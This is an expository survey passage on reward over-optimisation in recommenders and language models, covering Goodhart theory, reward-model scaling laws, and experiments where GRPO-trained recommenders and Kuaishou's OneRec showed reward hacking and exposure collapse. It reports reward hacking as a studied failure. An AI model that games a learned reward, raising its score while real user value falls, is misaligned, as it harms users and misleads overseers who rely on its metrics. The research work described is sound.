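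Miscalibration after selection can have causes other than noise in the model. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examined a relevance score at Microsoft Ads that was well calibrated when the model produced it. Other parts of the system then filtered the candidates before the auction, and the average gap between score and outcome rose from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points before filtering to about 8 points after it, although the model had not changed. The paper proves that a calibrated score stays calibrated if the system selects by that score alone. Calibration can fail when a filter uses further information that also predicts the outcome, because the ads that pass then differ from other ads with the same score.

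Scores can be too low as well as too high. In a simulation on Criteo data, Somani and colleagues kept the tenth of ads that a model with more information favoured, and the actual click rate was 6.8 percentage points above the score. When they kept mostly ads that this model disfavoured, the click rate was 7.7 points below the score.

To correct the overestimation, Microsoft recalibrated the score on candidates that had passed the filters. In a 20-day A/B test on 5% of search requests in two regions, this reduced the calibration error before the auction by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. Users saw fewer ads and clicked on them 1% to 2% more often, while revenue did not change significantly. The method relied on relevance judgements for ads that no user had seen, and a feed that learns from clicks has no such labels for posts it never displayed.

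### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed noise has light tails, meaning very large values are extremely rare. Fewer than 1% of draws that are at least four standard deviations above the average reach five. A post with a very high prediction is most likely a fairly good post with a fairly large positive error, because extreme quality or extreme error alone would be much less probable. With heavy-tailed noise, a single huge error is more probable than moderate contributions from both, and it can account for almost the whole prediction.

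Suppose a model predicts the true value exactly for 999 posts in 1,000, but a fault inflates its prediction for the other one by an amount that could be ten, a thousand or a million. If the pool contains any posts with inflated predictions, the ranker picks the one with the largest error. The true value of that post is about zero, the average of all posts.

| Candidates | True value of the pick, normal noise on every post | True value of the pick, exact except for one post in 1,000 |
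|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The mostly exact model is better for small pools but useless for large ones. A routine check could easily miss its failure on large pools, because the model would misorder two random posts only about once in a thousand comparisons.

The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes how selection generally behaves when errors are independent of the true value. If the error's tails are lighter than exponential, harder selection keeps raising the expected true value of the chosen item. If the error has heavy tails and the true value's tails are sufficiently lighter, that expected value eventually falls back to the average. It cannot fall below the average while the errors are independent. A feed that does worse than random selection must therefore have some other problem, such as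 errors that are largest where value is lowest, as in the construction by Majka and El-Mhamdi, or a proxy that breaks down outside its training range.

The heavy-tailed errors can all lie inside that range, among ordinary logged posts. They are probably more dangerous for signals with no natural ceiling, such as predicted viewing seconds, than for a predicted click probability, which cannot be wrong by more than one. Even a bounded error can cause a decline like the one in the table if it is large compared with the differences in value between posts.

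### A proxy that leaves something out

The model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, the source of the four-part feed example, contains no noise at all. The optimiser measures everything in its proxy perfectly, and the proxy simply omits some of what matters. The argument that this eventually lowers true utility has five premises:

1. True utility depends on a list of attributes, such as revenue and diversity, and more of any one is better if the others stay the same.
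2. Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up some of them.
3. The proxy counts only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.
4. The optimiser continues until the proxy is as high as resources allow.
5. For any level of utility, the affordable outcomes that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Nobody could keep cutting diversity for ever and make up for it with revenue.

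Suppose the proxy includes revenue but not diversity, and the optimiser has stopped while the feed still has some diversity. Cutting diversity slightly would free some of the user's attention, which the optimiser could use to increase revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy cannot have been at its maximum. The optimiser therefore stops only when every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level.

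Optimising the proxy can reduce utility without limit, provided that the lowest possible level of diversity is low enough. For any level of utility $u$, the feasible outcomes worth at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set, so one of them has the highest proxy score. If diversity can fall further, the optimiser can give up a little more of it for revenue and exceed that score. The outcome it finally reaches must therefore be worth less than $u$.

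In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts that the omitted attributes fall to their minimum but rejects the fifth premise as an account of why this is bad. The theorem shows only that optimisation would do harm if the minimum were low enough, which it may not be. In his example, a person cares about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can be negative, and resources require that $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising happiness alone raises the total $x + y$ from 4 to about 4.25 if the person starts with 2 of each, but lowers it from 6 to about 4.25 if they start with 3 of each. Neth also points out that the premise excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although a proxy can clearly do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

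He proposes two conditions to replace it. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible outcome with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible outcome with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's situation. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than leaving things alone.

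Suppose no attribute in the four-part feed can go below zero. The balanced outcome is then best, with a total of 20, so Minimal Balance holds. Maximising revenue and quality always ends at 14.1, and whether that is a loss depends on the starting point.

| Revenue, quality, diversity and well-being at the start | Total at the start | Total at the end | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 12 | 14.1 | fails |
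| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 16 | 14.1 | fails |
| 4, 4, 5, 5 | 18 | 14.1 | holds |

The best feed with no diversity has a total of 17.3, so only a feed that starts above that level satisfies Actual Balance. The feed that starts at 16 does not satisfy it but still ends up worse. Actual Balance therefore guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it.

A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the model rules out pure efficiency gains, since any increase in an attribute has a cost. A recommender can sometimes find a better post for the same slot without making anything else worse. The objection seems fair for early progress but weaker once the easy gains are gone, and the proof concerns the end point. Neth stresses that the result holds only in the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins.

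This model describes a system leaving its training range, not maximisation bias. It ends with a feed that has no diversity or community well-being, and the logs of an ordinary mixed feed would contain few, if any, examples of such a feed. More data about revenue and quality would not help.

### How far to push a reward model

To measure how soon harm begins, researchers need a measure of how hard a system has optimised. The usual choice is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the policy after optimisation, $\pi$, with the starting policy, $\pi_0$:

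$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_i \pi(i)\,\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi_0(i)}$$

Here $i$ runs over every item the policy could show, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the new policy shows more of the items that the old one rarely showed. If a feed used to show football in 10% of slots and now shows it in 50%, the divergence between the two mixes is 0.51.

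A simple way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which the starting policy produces $n$ options and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The divergence is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.40 for 10 options, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. Let $d$ be its square root. In the example with normal noise, the true value of the selected option is $0.92d$, $0.93d$ and $0.94d$ for these three pool sizes. So with light-tailed noise alone, true value rises almost linearly with $d$, and the prediction rises twice as fast.

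*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 experiment in which a "gold" model stood in for human judges, found curves that bend. It used language models of the GPT-3 generation. The gold score $R$, measured from the level of the starting policy, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where RL is reinforcement learning and each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. To find the peak for best-of-n, set the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero:

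$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, d^*$$

The ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ determines where both peaks lie. If it rises from 3 to 4, the best-of-n peak moves from $d = 1.5$ (choosing from about 25 options) to $d = 2$ (about 150 options), and the reinforcement learning peak moves from $d = 7.4$ to $d = 20$. A small error in estimating the ratio therefore matters much more for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at 2.7 times the peak distance.

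The researchers attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to noise, since ordinary noise would make the straight-line gain smaller than the proxy's own gain. They attribute the decline described by the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal failure. They did not measure the two effects separately, but this interpretation fits the steady fall in $\beta$ as they increased the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

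The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 options, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a given value of $d$ does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Because the gold model defined the correct answer, the experiment measured something like a prediction gap and left out any difference between what the labels reward and what people want.

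A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard objective as the expected reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence, where a larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to the original. In the 2022 experiment, the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It had an effect similar to stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Neth also considers stopping as soon as true utility starts to fall, but this requires somebody to notice the fall, and nobody observes user value directly in a feed.

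The penalty for diverging from the starting policy offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose that one video in a billion has a false reward of 1,000 and all the others have rewards close to zero. A policy that shows this video 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises its average reward by 10, at a divergence of 0.15. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.55. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors some policies earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the starting policy. The reward models they measured for language models appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed ones, because heavy tails are common in real data.

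The 2022 experiment did not produce a clear rule for how the amount of training data affects the curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes one. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers and the policy may move by a divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The reasoning is similar to that for the pool of candidates at the start of this section. In the theoretical model, $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. Beyond $K \approx \log M$, the comparisons provide no reliable information for further optimisation. For best-of-n, $K$ is close to $\log n - 1$, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies roughly doubling $n$. The extra gain is small, however.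 Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model with best-of-n, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. They could separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ statistically only for the larger reward models. The pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the labels. They have not yet tested it with human judges or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

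In the theory, the gain levels off but does not fall, because the ideal policy does not favour answers that the comparisons don't cover. A real reward model scores those answers by extrapolation, and some of the scores are much too high. The theoretical limit therefore reflects how much information the training range contains. The measured curves turn down largely because the policy acts on predictions outside that range.

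## Experiments in which recommenders exploited a learned reward

The language-model experiments needed a "gold" model to supply the right answers, but recommender researchers can use historical records instead. Public datasets such as Amazon's product reviews list each user's items in date order, so a researcher can hide the last item, give the recommender the rest and check whether the hidden item is among its top ten recommendations. The *hit rate* is the share of users for whom it is. Many papers also report NDCG, which gives higher scores to hits nearer the top, from 0.29 for tenth place to 1 for first.

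The hidden item is something the user chose, so these experiments can reveal a prediction gap but not a value gap. They are also subject to exposure bias. If the recommender picks a product the user would have loved but never came across, the test counts it as a miss.

### Rewards that rose while accuracy fell

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, trained a small language model to recommend products by generating their titles. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that, like OneRec's, judges each generated item against the rest of its group. They compared four rewards on Amazon's "Industrial and Scientific" products, with 16 products in each group:

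- *Exact match* gives 1 for the user's real next item and 0 for everything else.
- *Ranking* adds a penalty for each wrong item, which is largest for the wrong items that the model considered most probable.
- *Semantic* measures how close the generated item is in meaning to the real next item, according to a text-embedding model.
- *Collaborative* is the score that SASRec gives the generated item. SASRec is an older recommender that predicts a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones.

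| Recommender | Hit rate | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact match plus ranking | 17.07% | 0.126 |
| Trained on exact match | 17.05% | 0.122 |
| Trained on the semantic reward | 5.87% | 0.039 |
| Trained on the collaborative reward | 8.89% | 0.041 |
| SASRec itself | 10.88% | 0.081 |

During training, the semantic and collaborative rewards kept rising while accuracy declined, and Tan and colleagues concluded that both are prone to reward hacking. This did not happen with the exact-match reward. SASRec is a much weaker recommender than the best policies here, but that cannot explain all of the lost accuracy, because the policy trained on SASRec's scores did worse than SASRec itself.

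The semantic reward probably failed because the policy does not know the correct item and gains by hedging, even though the correct item always earns the highest possible score. Suppose a user's next purchase is equally likely to be any of ten products, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.5. Recommending one of the ten earns an average reward of 0.55. A generic product with a similarity of 0.7 to all ten earns 0.7, but is never the item the user buys. This failure would not require extreme optimisation, because the generic product is a bad recommendation for ordinary users too.

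An exact-match reward is hard to exploit because it is the true outcome, at least on the training data, but it gives information about only one item. *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a Meta model that recommends posts from Facebook Groups by generating three-part codes. In about 95% of the groups of posts generated in training, every post earned the same reward, usually because none was the right one. The advantages in those groups were all zero, so the model learned nothing from them. After 1,000 training steps the hit rate was 6.51%, slightly below the initial 6.67%. Adding a ranking reward made no difference. Learned scores are attractive because they give every generated item a different grade.

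*MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source framework for generative recommenders, reports a similar experiment. Its usual reward combines correctness with a ranking term. When the researchers replaced the ranking term with SASRec's scores, accuracy fell significantly while the reward kept rising, and they suspected reward hacking. The two projects share four authors and both used SASRec as the scorer, so this result is weaker support than an independent replication would be.

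### Fewer products in first place

In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined which part of the reward score leads to exploitation. They used Amazon's Beauty data (15,750 test users and 7,819 products) and its Sports and Outdoors data (19,679 test users and 10,052 products). They first trained a language model with half a billion parameters to imitate users' histories, which gave them a "supervised start". They then trained SASRec on the same histories, froze it, and used its raw score as the reward for 400 steps of GRPO with groups of 16.

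All of these experiments used two ways of naming products. *Semantic IDs* are short codes derived from a product's description, much like OneRec's codes for videos. *Atomic IDs* give each product a single token of its own. The results after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

Accuracy does not reveal how many different products users see, so Li and colleagues also measured exposure in three ways. The main one is the number of *distinct first-ranked items*, meaning how many different products appear in first place for at least one test user. *Coverage* is the share of the catalogue that appears in anybody's top ten. The *Gini coefficient* measures how unevenly the top-ten places are distributed. If $e(i)$ is the number of users who have product $i$ in their top ten, and the catalogue holds $n$ products, it is

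$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |e(i)-e(j)|}{2n\sum_i e(i)}$$

It is 0 when every product appears equally often and 0.75 when one product out of four takes every place. In a large catalogue the maximum is close to 1. The three measures can disagree because a product that one user sees adds as much to coverage as a product that everyone sees, and a count of first-ranked items ignores the other nine places.

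| Data and naming | Distinct first-ranked items | Coverage | Gini | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, semantic | 1,317 → 837 | 43.6% → 40.4% | 0.916 → 0.947 | 8.51% → 8.43% |
| Sports, semantic | 840 → 169 | 26.9% → 15.2% | 0.960 → 0.990 | 4.73% → 4.18% |
| Beauty, atomic | 857 → 544 | 32.5% → 23.7% | 0.940 → 0.962 | 8.99% → 8.88% |
| Sports, atomic | 463 → 168 | 16.3% → 8.3% | 0.975 → 0.990 | 4.87% → 4.96% |

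The arrows run from the supervised start to the policy after training on SASRec's scores. Li and colleagues define *exposure collapse* as a fall of at least 30% in distinct first-ranked items, and it occurred in all four settings. On Beauty with semantic IDs, 480 products stopped appearing in first place, but the hit rate fell by only about 13 users in 15,750, which is well within chance, so tracking the hit rate alone would not have revealed the collapse. Accuracy fell clearly only on Sports with semantic IDs, where the policy lost about one hit in nine.

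The average also obscures a fall in hit rate, in every setting, for users whose hidden item was of middling popularity (between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the catalogue). Their hit rate fell by 9% on Beauty and 56% on Sports with semantic IDs. On Sports with atomic IDs, it fell from 0.97% to 0.51%, even though the overall hit rate rose.

Two further runs tested whether reinforcement learning narrows exposure regardless of the reward. In the first, each generated product received a random reward, and the number of distinct items ranked first stayed within 21 of its starting value in every setting. This rules out narrowing as a side effect of GRPO itself, although the effects of random rewards tend to cancel out, and those of a consistent reward might not. In the second, the reward combined exact match with ranking. The number of distinct items ranked first rose on Beauty and fell by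 at most 13% on Sports, and the hit rate was at or above its starting value in all four settings. With semantic IDs, the second run's learning rate was more than three times that of the other runs, so the comparison is imperfect, but faster learning should have made any narrowing easier to see.

### Each product's average score

Li and colleagues then split SASRec's score for user $u$ and product $i$ into two parts:

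$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i)$$

The *item mean* $m(i)$ is product $i$'s average score over many users' histories, and the *residual* $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is the difference between user $u$'s score for the product and that average. The means were estimated before reinforcement learning by scoring the whole catalogue for 4,000 logged histories.

Suppose a popular shampoo has an average score of 6 and a beard oil has an average of 1. For a man with a beard, SASRec scores the shampoo 6.5 and the beard oil 5. The shampoo earns the higher reward, even though the beard oil's score reflects more about him, since it is 4 points above its average and the shampoo's is only 0.5 above.

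When the reward is the item mean alone, it is the same for every user. In each group, GRPO makes the products with the highest averages more probable, so the policy that maximises this reward would show everybody the same product. After 400 steps with semantic IDs, only 32 products ranked first across all 15,750 Beauty users, and only 15 across the 19,679 Sports users. Some personalisation remained from the supervised starting model, as the Beauty hit rate was 3.18%, compared with 1.30% when every user gets the products with the highest averages.

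*Per-item centring* subtracts the item mean and uses the residual as the reward. In the example, the shampoo earns 0.5 and the beard oil 4. *Per-item standardisation* also divides each residual by the standard deviation of that product's scores, because otherwise products whose scores vary widely between users can still earn the largest rewards. It sets a minimum for the divisor so that a product with nearly constant scores does not get a huge reward from a tiny difference.

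| With semantic IDs | Beauty: distinct first-ranked items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: distinct first-ranked items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random reward | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Exact match plus ranking | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |
| SASRec score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Item mean only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
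| Centred score | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| Standardised score | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |
| SASRec ranks the catalogue directly | 3,407 | 6.95% | 1,356 | 3.81% |

On Sports, standardisation put almost ten times as many different products in first place as the raw score did, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. On Beauty, centring reduced the hit rate by about 0.3 percentage points compared with the raw score and by about 0.4 compared with the start, both statistically significant differences. Standardisation was also significantly less accurate than the start.

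Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, since centring changes what the reward measures. The raw score reflects how likely the user is to choose a product, while the centred score reflects how much more likely this user is to choose it than other people are. Popular products are often the right answer, so subtracting the average discards useful information. On Beauty with semantic IDs, the hit rate for users whose hidden item was very popular was 14.2% under standardisation and 15.6% under the raw score. For users whose hidden item was of middling popularity, it was 4.0% under standardisation and 3.2% under the raw score.

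A partial correction may be better. With half of the item mean removed, the Beauty policy had 1,349 distinct first-ranked items and a hit rate of 8.50%, both almost the same as at the start. On Sports, the same change left only 364 distinct items. With atomic IDs, both full corrections were slightly more accurate than the raw score, but on Sports they left 266 and 366 distinct items, fewer than the 463 at the start.

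Standard remedies did little. Making the KL divergence penalty ten times as strong raised the number of distinct items on Beauty only from 837 to 847. Standardising each user's scores across all products did not help consistently either, probably because GRPO already compares products within a single user's group. A direct penalty on popular products worked better on Beauty, giving 1,377 distinct items with no loss of accuracy, but it left only 349 on Sports. Popularity, measured as the logarithm of an item's purchase count, explains only part of the variation in item means, 38% on Beauty and 67% on Sports.

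Li and colleagues found the same narrowing when they replaced SASRec with each of three other scorers, and both corrections widened exposure again in every case. The experiments are all small and offline, and use language models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### Whether exposure collapse is extremal failure

SASRec's score tracked its goal inside the training range, which is a condition for extremal failure. Its top ten products from the Beauty catalogue contain the hidden item 6.95% of the time, while ten picked at random would contain it 0.13% of the time.

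The narrowing also grew with optimisation, as expected under extremal failure. With atomic IDs on Beauty, the model ranked 857 distinct items first before training. Li and colleagues trained it at three learning rates, and the count fell to 776 at the lowest, 544 at the middle and 482 at the highest. The reward for one user and one product also has no term for how many other users see that product. The proxy for the four-part feed similarly left out diversity.

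SASRec's own ranking is the strongest evidence against this reading. Sorting the whole catalogue by SASRec's score maximises that score for each user, so if very high scores caused the problem, sorting should produce the narrowest exposure. Instead, it produces 3,407 distinct first-ranked items on Beauty, more than twice as many as the supervised start. The collapsed policy had therefore moved only part of the way towards maximising its reward, apparently in the direction that was easiest to learn.

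A plausible mechanism is that the policy uses the same parameters for every user. A product with a high average earns a good reward in nearly every group where it appears, so updates from different users reinforce one another. The residual raises the same product's reward for some users and lowers it for others, so the policy has to learn which user histories predict each effect. In 400 steps it may learn mostly the product averages. Li and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, and they caution that training on the two parts separately does not show how much of the original collapse each one caused.

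The flaw was also detectable in the logs before training began, which counts against extremal failure. The item means came entirely from logged histories, and subtracting them was enough to widen exposure. On balance, exposure collapse looks like a bias already present inside the training range that reinforcement learning amplified.

The falls in accuracy are harder to classify. If a policy on Beauty fully maximised SASRec's score, its hit rate would drop from 8.51% to 6.95%. That would be over-optimisation, but it could happen simply because SASRec is a worse predictor than the policy it is rewarding. The results of Tan and colleagues and of MiniOneRec come closer to extremal failure, with rewards rising as accuracy fell, as in the bending curves for language models. Settling whether these are extremal failures would require measuring SASRec's errors on the products the policy moved towards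 and comparing them with its errors on the products the policy started from.

### Gains and sudden breakdowns with another reward model

Training on a frozen recommender's scores does not always do damage. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, a study by the University of Science and Technology of China and Kuaishou, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used DIN, a click-prediction model that gives more weight to the past items most relevant to the candidate. The policy generated 32 products for each user, and DIN ranked them. The top five earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0. The researchers also kept training the policy on users' real next items, partly to limit reward hacking.

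The paper compares GRPO, four related methods and its own new method, GBPO, which limits the size of every update. The table gives hit rates for TIGER, a generative recommender. The results for top-five rewards are averages over three runs, and those for raw DIN scores come from single runs.

| Data | Supervised start | GRPO, top-five reward | GBPO, top-five reward | GRPO, raw score | GBPO, raw score |
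|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 6.82% | 7.34% | 7.75% | 6.47% | 6.87% |
| Toys | 5.83% | 6.08% | 7.71% | 5.21% | 6.98% |
| Sports | 3.91% | 4.17% | 4.78% | 3.79% | 4.59% |

With the top-five reward, all six methods beat the supervised start on these three datasets and on a set of Steam game reviews. But these figures for GRPO and the other existing methods come from the best checkpoint, which the researchers chose by accuracy on a separate set of hidden items. Training usually broke down soon afterwards. Zheng and colleagues stopped a run when its hit rate fell more than two percentage points below its previous best, which happened in all 60 TIGER runs with the five existing methods and in 28 of 45 runs with a second recommender. In 75 of these 88 runs, the hit rate dropped by more than two points in a single pass through the data. None of the 21 GBPO runs broke down.

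The paper attributes these breakdowns to the way the methods calculate updates, which is to multiply the advantage by the ratio of an item's current probability to its probability at the start of the pass. If an item has become ten times as probable and then receives a negative advantage, the push against it can be about ten times as strong, so a few such items can dominate training. In the experiments, sudden jumps in the size of negative updates coincided with the drops in accuracy. GBPO used the same DIN rewards and stayed stable, so the optimiser seems to be the main cause. The published curves show accuracy, the randomness of the policy's choices and the size of updates, but not whether the reward rose as accuracy fell, so these breakdowns are not evidence of reward hacking.

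The raw-score results fit the other experiments better. When the researchers replaced the top-five reward with DIN's scores, GRPO finished below the supervised start on all three datasets. GBPO's gains shrank on Toys and Sports and nearly vanished on Beauty, where its NDCG fell from 0.037 to 0.033. The top-five reward depends on the order of the scores but not their size, which limits how far one inflated score can distort an update.

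The choice of scorer seems to matter less. With a SASRec-style model in place of DIN, again rewarding only the top five, GBPO reached hit rates of 7.96% on Beauty, 8.69% on Toys and 4.85% on Sports. Accuracy collapsed when Tan and colleagues used the same type of scorer. The two set-ups differ in the form of the reward, the continued training on real next items and the selection of the best checkpoint, and no experiment has isolated the effect of each.

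Reinforcement learning may not be necessary to get the benefit. In a single-run comparison, Zheng and colleagues also trained the policy to copy DIN's relative preferences among the candidates directly. This method, called *distillation*, scored higher than GBPO on six of twelve accuracy measures and lower on the other six.

Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy but not exposure, so their gains could have come with a narrower range of recommended products. Li and colleagues saw this happen when they repeated their Beauty experiment with a language model three times as large. Training on SASRec's scores raised the hit rate from 7.44% to 7.77%, while the number of distinct first-ranked items fell from 841 to 648.

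## Reward optimisation in a live video feed

Kuaishou runs its generative recommender in an app with 400 million daily users, so it can see how people react to new recommendations. Researchers who work from old purchase records can't, although they can see a reward score rise while accuracy falls. Kuaishou described the system in *OneRec Technical Report* (June 2025) and the next version in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (August 2025). The figures in both reports come from the company's own tests.

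### The preference score

In production, OneRec trains on a single number that the OneRec Team call the P-Score. The network that computes it has a separate branch that learns to predict each kind of reaction, such as a like, a comment or a long view. A final layer combines the branches' internal results with data about the user and the video, and outputs a number $p$ between 0 and 1.

Training compares $p$ with all the reactions at once. If $y_x$ is 1 when the user had reaction $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_x$ is the weight on that reaction, the loss is

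$$L = -\sum_x w_x\left[\,y_x \log p + (1-y_x)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the value that a perfectly fitted network would output:

$$p^*(u,i) = \frac{\sum_x w_x\,P(x \mid u,i)}{\sum_x w_x}$$

Suppose the weights are 1 for a long view, 2 for a like and 3 for a comment, and the chances of these reactions are 50%, 4% and 2%. The ideal score is then $(0.50 + 0.08 + 0.06)/6$, or about 0.11, which is X's weighted sum divided by the total of the weights. The OneRec Team present the P-Score as a more personal alternative to such sums, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and with a perfect fit the score would differ between users only because their predicted probabilities differ. The team adjust the weights until the score ranks videos better on every reaction. This tests the score against logged engagement, so it can't reveal a value gap.

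### A higher predicted reward and almost no extra time

The team first used a simpler reward to find out what reinforcement learning could achieve. This reward, *predicted view-through*, was the probability that a user would watch a video, as estimated by a ranking model already in service at Kuaishou. They expected it to correspond to watch time and to app stay time, the total time a user spends in the app. They tried several training set-ups on live users and compared each with Kuaishou's older, multi-stage recommender.

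The arrows in the table run from the set-up before each change to the set-up after it. All figures except predicted view-through are differences from the older recommender.

| Change | Predicted view-through | Watch time | App stay time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add reinforcement learning, 32 videos generated per request | +8.08% | +1.62% → +3.17% | −0.10% → +0.39% | −4.18% → −9.87% |
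| Add reinforcement learning, 128 videos generated | +6.61% | +4.61% → +5.22% | +1.11% → +1.49% | −12.75% → −15.06% |
| Add reinforcement learning, 512 videos generated | +2.05% | +6.32% → +5.88% | +1.66% → +1.75% | −15.54% → −13.88% |
| Train on the most probable codes instead of random samples | +1.45% | +4.45% → +5.35% | +1.16% → +1.76% | −13.61% → −13.30% |
| Sample training videos from the current policy instead of the pre-trained model | +5.61% | +5.35% → +6.19% | +1.51% → +1.56% | −13.51% → −13.89% |

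Sampling training videos from the current policy rather than a frozen starting model increases the optimisation pressure, because each round of the search continues from where the previous one ended instead of staying near the starting model. In *OneRec Technical Report*, this raised the predicted reward by 5.61% but app stay time by only 0.04%. The paper attributes this to a poorly defined reward, which led to "slight reward hacking".

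That result is weak compared with the other rows. When the team added reinforcement learning, each 1% of extra predicted reward came with 0.04 to 0.06 percentage points of extra stay time. At that rate, a 5.61% rise in predicted reward should have added 0.25 to 0.34 points. The gain of 0.04% is also below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as significant in its main tests, so there may have been no gain. Watch time did rise by 0.79%, which means users spent slightly more of their time in the app watching videos.

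These figures are consistent with two possible failures. The ranking model may have overestimated view-through for the videos that the policy moved towards, which would be a prediction gap. Alternatively, people may have watched those videos as predicted without staying in the app any longer. The OneRec Team's explanation fits the second better. Telling the two apart would require each policy's actual view-through rate, but the published results give only the predicted one.

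Stay time levelled off but did not fall, so this is not over-optimisation in the strict sense. The test with 512 generated videos comes closer, because reinforcement learning raised the predicted reward by 2.05% and lowered watch time by 0.41%. Stay time still rose slightly in that test, so whether it shows over-optimisation depends on whether watch time or stay time is treated as the true outcome.

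The 13% to 15% fall in videos viewed is much larger than any of these changes, but reinforcement learning did not cause most of it. With 128 generated videos, the fall was already 12.75% before reinforcement learning began. It also grew from 4.18% to 15.54% as the number of generated videos rose from 32 to 512, with no reinforcement learning involved. Predicted view-through rose at the same time, so the likely cause is best-of-n selection from a larger pool. (For the change to sampling from the current policy, the published table gives the relative change in videos viewed as −13.89%, apparently a copying error. The two set-ups differ by about 0.4%.)

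Watch time rose by 6% while views fell by 14%, so users of the best-performing set-up watched each video for about 23% longer than under the old system. A shift towards longer videos would produce this pattern. The OneRec Team took the fall in views as a warning that watch time can rise without recommendations improving, though fewer, longer views aren't necessarily worse for the user. When they replaced predicted view-through with the P-Score, reinforcement learning raised stay time by 0.26% in the main app and 0.22% in Kuaishou Lite, a slimmer version with its own feed. The number of videos viewed also rose, by 0.17% and 0.35% respectively.

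*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar result from another industrial recommender. In a live test, reinforcement learning improved some of the offline reward measures, but three engagement measures changed by between −0.09% and +0.14%, none significantly. The researchers then limited the updates to cases where the reward model seemed locally reliable. In a later test, the same three measures rose by 0.27% to 0.43%, all significantly. The two tests ran in different weeks of March with separate control groups, so they are only roughly comparable.

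### Codes that belong to no video

Reinforcement learning also made OneRec worse at generating codes for real videos. After this training, more than half of the three-part codes it generated matched nothing in Kuaishou's catalogue. The OneRec Team attribute this to the *squeezing effect*, which results from how a model redistributes probability when training penalises one of its choices.

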